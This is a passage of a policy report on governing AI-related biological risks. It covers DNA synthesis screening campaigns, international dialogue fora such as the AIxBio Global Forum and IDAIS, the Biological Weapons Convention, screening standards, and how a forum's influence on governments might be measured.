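Advocates can reply that screening also works against someone who uses an open model, a textbook or no AI at all. The DNA suppliers themselves asked for the rule, and Diggans told *Wired* that anyone who can make DNA should know what they are making and for whom (Quartz, 2026). The signatories also include critics of the AI industry, such as Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.

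The criticism would be right if AI companies used their support for screening to argue against rules for their own models. Anthropic, at least, proposed federal duties for AI developers in the same month. Legislators could ask the other companies whether they would accept similar duties and help pay for free screening tools for small suppliers.

### How broad is the agreement?

Many of the organisations in this field have ties to one another, and some share funding. Sentinel Bio, a funder, published a strategy for securing the DNA supply chain on IFP's website in June, the same month as IFP's open letter, which two Sentinel Bio leaders signed. Sentinel Bio also helped to fund the laboratory trial with beginners. In the strategy, Monrad and colleagues set "victory conditions" for 2030.

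Endorsements from ten organisations with the same funder are not ten independent judgements. Sharing a funder doesn't make the organisations insincere, since funders naturally choose groups that already agree with them. Endorsements from colleagues are not independent of each other either. Twist, Ansa, OpenAI, FAI and Sentinel Bio, together with their affiliates, accounted for 18 of the 68 names on the letter.

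The agreement still extends well beyond one group. The DNA and AI companies have their own money, and their commercial interests differ. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Alex Tabarrok, a free-market economist, also signed, as did the head of American Compass, a conservative think tank. Campaigners could reduce the remaining doubt by naming their main funders beside each joint letter, so that readers could see how many separate sources of support there were.

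### Does screening crowd out preparedness?

Gronvall's call for more spending on vaccines and hospitals would be an argument against screening if the two competed for federal money, but they seem to compete little so far. S. 3741 authorises no spending, and H.R. 3029 would only redirect money within NIST. Hopkins reports that staff and budget cuts have stalled important biosecurity work at the health department, but nothing suggests that the money went to screening.

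A senator may have time for only one biosecurity bill, and screening is attractive partly because it costs the government so little. Advocates argue that screening is a good first choice. Hopkins cites a February 2026 article in which Sentinel Bio, a funder, explains why it was "doubling down" on screening after evaluating more than 200 other physical chokepoints. Hovde and colleagues cite a British cost-benefit analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on compulsory screening.

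On that estimate, screening would be worth its cost if the true benefit were at least 29% of the figure in the analysis (1 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.29). Nobody knows the probability of an attack well enough to rule out a lower benefit. Even if screening is worth its cost, Gronvall's objection could hold, because vaccines or better hospitals might return more for the same money. To answer it, advocates would need to compare the options using the same assumptions about risk. NTI's endorsement points to one way to reduce the conflict, since S. 3741 would also start a wider review of federal biosecurity powers, which could include preparedness.

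### Opposition and lobbying

No trade association or campaign group seems to have organised publicly against compulsory screening. Individual critics have objected to government control over the list of sequences, and Quartz mentions opponents whose argument is about how to decide which combinations of nucleic acids to restrict. The House science committee's preference for voluntary standards and the shortage of time in Congress are probably greater obstacles than any of these critics.

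The silence may be misleading, because the companies with the most to lose are those that don't screen, and they have little reason to say so publicly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) says that some of them are in the United States and many are abroad. These companies could lobby in private, or do nothing and let the bills lapse.

Lobbying disclosures would show part of this. Organisations that employ lobbyists and exceed certain limits must report every three months which issues they worked on, which chambers or agencies they contacted and roughly how much they spent. They don't have to report which side they took or which members they met. A company that supports a mandate in public but lobbies privately for a longer deadline or a narrower list could file a report that looks the same as one from a company that also supports the mandate in private. The reports would also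 leave out much of the campaign, because open letters, published articles and testimony at public hearings don't count as lobbying contacts.

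## International dialogue fora and what they produce

No legislature can set rules for every country that makes or buys synthetic DNA, so people who want common safeguards across borders work largely through dialogue fora. These are standing or repeated meetings where officials, companies and scientists try to agree on findings and recommendations. Most have no legal power, so their value depends on what others do with their conclusions.

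### The AIxBio Global Forum

In a report, NTI recommended an international forum on "AIxBio", the overlap between AI and the life sciences. It held the first meeting online on 10 and 11 April 2024. According to NTI, more than 25 people took part, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the UK and the United States. They pointed out that no global platform existed for sharing safeguards in this field. They also wanted to involve countries without advanced AI, because the benefits of AI take investment but, as one participant put it, "the risks will come for free".

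The AIxBio Global Forum aims to build a shared understanding of the risks, spread practical safeguards and promote national and global rules. Small technical working groups prepare material for the full forum to discuss. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* puts the membership at more than 25 but names only the 19 who wanted to publicise their role, so at least seven are anonymous. The named members include people from Twist Bioscience, Google DeepMind, RAND, Tianjin University, the Indian Institute of Science and a university in Jordan.

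In 2025 the forum issued a statement, which now has 43 signatories (NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*). The signatories warn that AI could help more people cause harm and increase the harm that a skilled attacker can do. They write that without adequate safeguards, an attack with an AI-designed agent worse than anything in nature "could be feasible within the next few years".

The statement's signatories ask only that governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society work together on rules and technical safeguards. They mention DNA synthesis screening only as a defence that AI might help people evade. NTI published more specific advice under its own name in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. NTI wants governments and private funders to pay for safeguards, and life-science funders to consider biosecurity when they award grants.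 The signatories did not necessarily endorse this advice.

Six of the 19 named members are missing from the list of signatories, including the one from Google DeepMind. They may have joined the forum later, or their employers may not let them sign such statements, so their absence doesn't show that they disagreed.

### How a meeting leads to a safeguard

After the first meeting, NTI announced that the forum would develop a research agenda, a list of questions for scientists and funders to pursue. Two working groups, with more than 50 experts between them, met that autumn. According to Teran, writing for NTI, the group on biological design tools recommended screening that could judge a protein by its structure or predicted function. It also supported a standard way to record how someone had designed a sequence.

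A year later, NTI and Lattice Automation had designed and piloted such a standard, the Biodesign Metadata Exchange, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter made up of organisations' own reports. The project can't have originated at the meeting, because Teran wrote in 2024 that it was already under way. The experts may have improved the design, though there is no public record of what they changed.

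Unusually, the organisation that ran the forum was also helping to build the standard, so it could act on the recommendation itself, whereas a recommendation to a health ministry depends on an official taking it up.

The other working group asked for horizon scanning, a search for technical advances that might change the risk. For each scan, NTI consults about 10 to 20 experts, and the working group reviews the draft (NTI). Inviting the same experts back makes the scans easier to compare but could also repeat the same blind spots.

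*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes technical progress up to spring 2026 as steady and incremental, and policy changes as more consequential. It reports that private companies increasingly own valuable training data, which may keep some models away from attackers but also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do. Over the next two to five years, the experts interviewed are most concerned about a laboratory in which AI designs molecules, machines test them, and the results continuously retrain the model. The interviews ended on 1 April, and Teran had to add a supplement because two major AI models came out later that month.

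Her most useful criticism for policymakers is that researchers have produced many measurements without first agreeing how much risk is acceptable. In a hypothetical case, a new model gives the right advice on 70% of difficult laboratory problems, up from 60%. A regulator who has already decided to require tighter access controls at 65% would know to impose them. Without such a threshold, the result might lead only to another study.

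In August 2026 the forum gained a third group, on conducting and reporting biological tests of AI. NTI runs it with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, and its members come from China, the EU, the UK and the United States. The group will publish shared terms and a minimum list of what testers should report (NTI). Its outline separates tests of a model, of a complete system, of safeguards and of how much AI improves people's performance. According to the outline, none of these directly measures biological risk (NTI (2026)). Shared terms could prevent a familiar mistake, in which later documents cite a high score on a written virology test as proof that beginners can make a virus.

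### The London statement of April 2026

Scientists from China and the West also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in Oxford in 2023. At the 2024 meeting in Venice, for example, the first day's discussions became the basis of a statement, which the scientists presented directly to a group of policymakers on the second day, according to EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

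The Safe AI Forum and an AI governance programme at Oxford University hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the attending scientists and governance experts drafted and signed a joint statement. The best known of them are the founders of the dialogues: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University.

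The signatories consider AI-assisted cyberattacks the more immediate danger, with biological misuse "not far behind". To reduce the biological risk, they ask developers to combine several safeguards, and propose limiting the most dangerous capabilities and datasets to verified users until broader defences improve. For models with public weights, they suggest filtering hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data, but admit that this can't be a lasting solution by itself.

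They also want the leading AI countries to develop their own ability to test whether a model gives experts or beginners meaningful help with biological misuse. Oversight would be tiered, like the biosafety levels that match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of its microbes. Authorities would get early access to the most worrying systems, so that developers don't make every important judgment alone.

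The signatories don't say where the tiers should begin or what an authority could do after a bad result. They are firmer on cyberattacks, calling for a legal agreement that sets capability thresholds to trigger testing and delayed release. The biological section has no equivalent, although a dangerous biological model could not be recalled either once its weights were public.

The request is for governments and experts to coordinate on "comprehensive and mandatory" DNA synthesis screening as an immediate priority. This is much more specific than the AIxBio forum's statement, but it does not set a minimum sequence length, rules for exports or a deadline.

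The evidence section is fair but selective. The signatories say that, as of mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. That fits the large trial with beginners, but they leave out the trial's main result, that AI had no clear benefit on the core tasks.

Even the shared text differs between its English and Chinese versions. At the end of the English text, the stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The definitions of a non-state actor also differ. The English definition covers non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers actors without a government's authorisation. A private firm hired by a government to attack someone could therefore meet the English definition but not the Chinese one.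 Officials would have to resolve this difference before they used the term in an agreement.

### The treaty that already exists

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and has almost 190 member states. Member states may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not acquire weapons or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, or help anyone else do so.

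Because the ban depends on purpose and not on a list, it applies to an agent that AI has designed just as it does to anthrax. A design that exists only on a computer is less clearly covered, because the treaty bans agents, not information. But a state that designed an agent as a weapon would arguably have begun to develop it.

Members must also prevent people in their own territory from doing what the treaty prohibits. As Alexanian and colleagues argued, this gives governments a legal reason to regulate DNA suppliers. But the treaty doesn't mention screening, and no international inspector checks how well countries meet the obligation.

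The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system because its negotiators could not agree on one during the Cold War. Inspections are also difficult because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample can grow into a large stock after the inspectors have left. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and biodefence secrets.

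Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are expected to report each year on their laboratories and outbreaks, but many don't. A state that suspects a violation can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software might find suspicious patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but it would not give inspectors access to a closed laboratory.

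At their 2022 Review Conference, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. Its subjects include verification and a permanent way to review advances in science and technology. Much of the debate about scientific review was over who should do it. A small panel could work quickly and in depth, while a body open to every member would have more legitimacy but might turn into another diplomatic negotiation. Draft plans combined the two.

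In December 2024, the Biological Weapons Convention's working group came close to a deal on two mechanisms, one for reviewing science and one for international cooperation. The deal needed consensus, so a few objections blocked it. Members had given the group until the end of 2025 at the latest to finish its work. The next Review Conference is due by the end of 2027, and if members still haven't agreed by then, it will be their best opportunity to set up a review body. Without such a body, a conference every five years or so is far too slow to keep up with AI.

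The convention may discourage some useful research. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, warns that studying how AI assists weapons development, or publishing the results, may inadvertently violate the convention. Genuine safety research has a peaceful purpose, so the risk of a violation is probably small, but a cautious university might still refuse permission. Members could reduce the problem by agreeing on what counts as responsible testing.

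### Turning agreement into practice

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a non-profit organisation in Geneva that NTI founded. It opened in 2024 and works on the technical details that diplomats usually leave out. Its free screening software, the Common Mechanism, compares an order with known hazards and then checks whether a match is really to an ordinary, harmless gene.

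IBBIS also runs a portal where suppliers and software developers can have their screening evaluated on a standard set of sequences from NIST. In a hypothetical set of 200 hazards and 800 harmless sequences, program A might miss 10 hazards (5%) and wrongly flag 40 harmless sequences (5%), while program B misses 20 hazards (10%) but wrongly flags only 8 harmless sequences (1%). The test lets people compare the programs, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch 10 more hazards.

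IBBIS also co-authored the research in *Science* on AI-redesigned proteins. Some of the data could have helped an attacker, so the researchers restricted it to people who pass a check. Tessa and Anemone's newsletter calls this the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous data. Other journals can now copy this arrangement, which is easier than following a general appeal for responsible publishing.

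The standard ISO 20688-2 does a different job. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, brings together national standards bodies, whose experts draft a text and whose members vote on it. Part 2 of the standard, published in 2024, covers gene fragments, genes and genomes made of double-stranded DNA. It includes biosecurity along with ordinary matters such as quality control and delivery. (Part 1 deals with oligonucleotides, which are shorter pieces.)

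A supplier that wants to follow the standard has to write down its procedures, train its staff and keep evidence that they followed them. An outside auditor can then check this evidence. A certificate mainly shows that the company has a working process, while a test set shows how many hazards its software misses. Buyers would need both, because employees may be able to ignore the software's warnings, and even careful employees can't review a hazard it never flags.

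An ISO committee can have more practical influence than a conference of ministers because governments can refer to its standard in regulation instead of writing their own, and suppliers could use the same certificate in several countries.

### Biosecurity at the AI summits

Governments have also discussed the subject at a series of AI summits. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed that AI could pose "severe risks" by meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed, but China did not.

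The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment and wider access to AI. Its final declaration did not repeat Seoul's warning about biological weapons, and neither the United States nor the UK signed it. The biological evidence appeared in the first International AI Safety Report, which a team led by Bengio had prepared for the summit. Wording agreed at one summit can be dropped at the next because no organisation is responsible for carrying it forward.

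India hosted the next summit in February 2026. On its last day, Bengio stressed the importance of independent scientific assessment at a session with ministers (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)). A panel then discussed who should do the checking in a country as varied as India. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) has a summary and transcript of the panel.

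A biosecurity specialist on the panel argued that controls on laboratories and shipments miss a growing share of the risk because AI has moved more of the work to the design stage. He said a single authority in Delhi could not keep up. He wanted universities and institutes to give their existing biosafety and information-security officers more power, and to train review panels in both AI and biology. He also suggested that funders could add questions about AI to their grant reviews.

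Local officers are more likely to know what a laboratory is really doing, and can ask about a project long before an inspector visits. But they work for the institution they check, which may not welcome a delay to a prestigious grant. The panel acknowledged that expertise and attitudes to compliance vary widely, so good institutes might improve their oversight while weak ones do nothing.

The specialist proposed giving local officers clear channels for reporting to central leaders. That would help, but the centre would also have to set minimum duties and inspect some institutions itself. The new US research policy similarly combines institutional committees with a national review body.

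Another speaker defended open-source tools, which scientists in poorer countries often depend on, and preferred to restrict particular dangerous capabilities. The same speaker proposed that an independent AI safety institute with formal links to government assess the risks every six months. The ideas are practical, but the panel had no authority to make anyone carry them out.

### Following one recommendation

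Synthesis screening is the best case for testing whether a forum's recommendations lead to rules, because a recommendation, a standard and a national policy all exist for it. In 2020 an expert group convened by NTI and the World Economic Forum recommended a common screening tool for suppliers worldwide.

| Date | Event | Link with earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Expert group recommends a common screening tool | Starting point |
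| 2024 | IBBIS opens and takes over the tool's development | **Documented:** NTI supported the recommendation, funded early work and founded IBBIS |
| 2024 | ISO publishes 20688-2 | **Plausible:** suppliers and biosecurity experts were discussing similar measures |
| 2025 | IBBIS offers evaluations with NIST's test set | **Documented**, but the test set came from the US government |
| April 2026 | London signatories call for mandatory screening | **Plausible:** they refer to existing national rules in general |
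| November 2026 | The White House issues NSTM-6 | **Documented** link to a presidential order of May 2025; a link to any forum is only plausible |

President Trump ordered a replacement for the old framework 11 months before the London meeting, so the London statement can't have started the process that led to NSTM-6. The statement might have encouraged officials to finish the replacement, as might the June open letter from AI executives described in Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*, but no public record seems to show that either did.

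The influence of ISO 20688-2 on NSTM-6 is also uncertain. NIST may borrow from the ISO standard when it writes the policy's standards, and a citation there would document the link.

The free tool is the clearest success, and the experts had an organisation ready to do the work. Only governments could make screening compulsory, and they had many other reasons to act, including their own security concerns and pressure from domestic suppliers. A forum probably has more influence on how people screen than on whether a government requires screening.

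### What the fora do well, and whom they leave out

Private meetings let people discuss weaknesses they would not describe in public. A DNA supplier can explain how a customer nearly deceived it, and a scientist can admit that a test is poor. Privacy matters most between China and the United States, whose governments find official cooperation on biosecurity difficult. Teran considers unofficial talks between the two countries' experts effective, though she gives no measure of their effect.

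One result is a joint statement by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. It supports exchanges and training for younger specialists and reaffirms the shared view that nobody should ever create mirror organisms (NTI). If relations between the US and Chinese governments improve, officials will have an agreed text to start from.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network, includes the EU and nine countries, among them Kenya, Singapore and the United States (UK AISI). Neither China nor India is a member. The AIxBio forum's group on testing works on similar topics with Chinese participants, so the overlap has some value.

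Organisers choose who attends and tend to invite people they already know. About two-thirds of the signatories of the AIxBio statement work in North America or Europe. Some come from Nigeria and India, but the forum's newest group draws only on China, the EU, the UK and the United States. This is practical because most organisations that test AI for biological risks are in those places, but countries that only buy AI systems will have to rely on the group's reporting rules without having helped to write them.

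People in poorer countries might, for example, ask whether a test works in their languages or whether a safeguard blocks a small public-health laboratory. Paying for their time would probably help more than letting them attend online for free, because a scientist with few colleagues may not be able to leave her work for a three-day meeting.

The same people also appear repeatedly. Bengio and Yao helped lead the London meeting and had both signed the AIxBio statement. Piers Millett, who heads IBBIS, and James Diggans of Twist are listed as members of the forum. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed the Venice statement, chairs the European committee on AI standards, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Such people can carry an idea from a discussion into a technical document, but their repeated signatures, like those in the US campaign, add little independent support.

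New platforms keep appearing. In the same month as the London dialogue, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI and biological and nuclear weapons (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026). Imperial College London is setting up a biosecurity network and planned a roundtable during the 2026 UN General Assembly (Imperial College London, *Biosecurity in the Age of Engineering Biology*). Imperial's interest in developing treatments quickly differs somewhat from the other fora's focus on prevention, but all compete for the time of a small number of specialists.

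The results of these dialogues aren't legally binding, so a company can sign a statement and change nothing. The lack of legal force also explains why people from rival countries can agree in three days, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention have negotiated for years. But it also means a forum needs some other way to find out whether anyone acted.

### How to test a forum's effect

Published minutes would be a good start. They could list the proposals, the reasons for accepting or rejecting them and the main disagreements without naming speakers or revealing hazardous details. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance goes further by publishing transcripts, including one from a nearly three-hour discussion of safe and trustworthy AI (United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*). The software-generated text isn't an official record, but it lets outsiders see what participants discussed.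 A fully public meeting would be less useful for sensitive biosecurity work because people would be more guarded.

Each recommendation also needs a responsible party and a deadline, so that people can tell whether it was carried out. For example, "Governments should coordinate on screening" could become "By June 2028, the standards agencies of five named countries will accept one another's screening tests." A forum could then publish whether the agencies did so and, if they refused, their reasons.

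Thresholds would make technical advice easier to check. Participants in a RAND workshop on AI and biosecurity recommended specific indicators and "if–then" rules that tie particular results to particular safeguards (*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*). The AIxBio forum could add similar indicators and rules to its horizon scans, then record a year later whether the indicators had changed and whether anyone had responded.

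Adoption of a forum's recommendations is, on its own, weak evidence that the forum influenced governments. Suppose governments adopt 8 of a forum's 20 recommendations within two years, and also adopt 7 of 20 similar proposals that the forum considered and left out. The difference is only one measure. Nobody could make this comparison unless the forum published the proposals it left out. Even then, its members may have picked the ideas that governments already liked.

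Technical help is easier to test fairly. IBBIS could invite 40 suppliers to improve their screening, help 20 of them, chosen at random, first, and later send all 40 the same kind of harmless test order. If the first group correctly flagged 85% of the orders and the second 65%, the help probably accounted for much of the 20-point difference. The remaining suppliers would then get the same help.

The new group on testing AI could measure its effect more easily. Before publishing its minimum reporting list, it could count how many developers already disclose each item, then repeat the count a year later. The International Network has also published best practices (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*), so a rise in disclosure might have more than one cause. If a developer cited the list in its next model report, that would be much better evidence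 of the list's effect.
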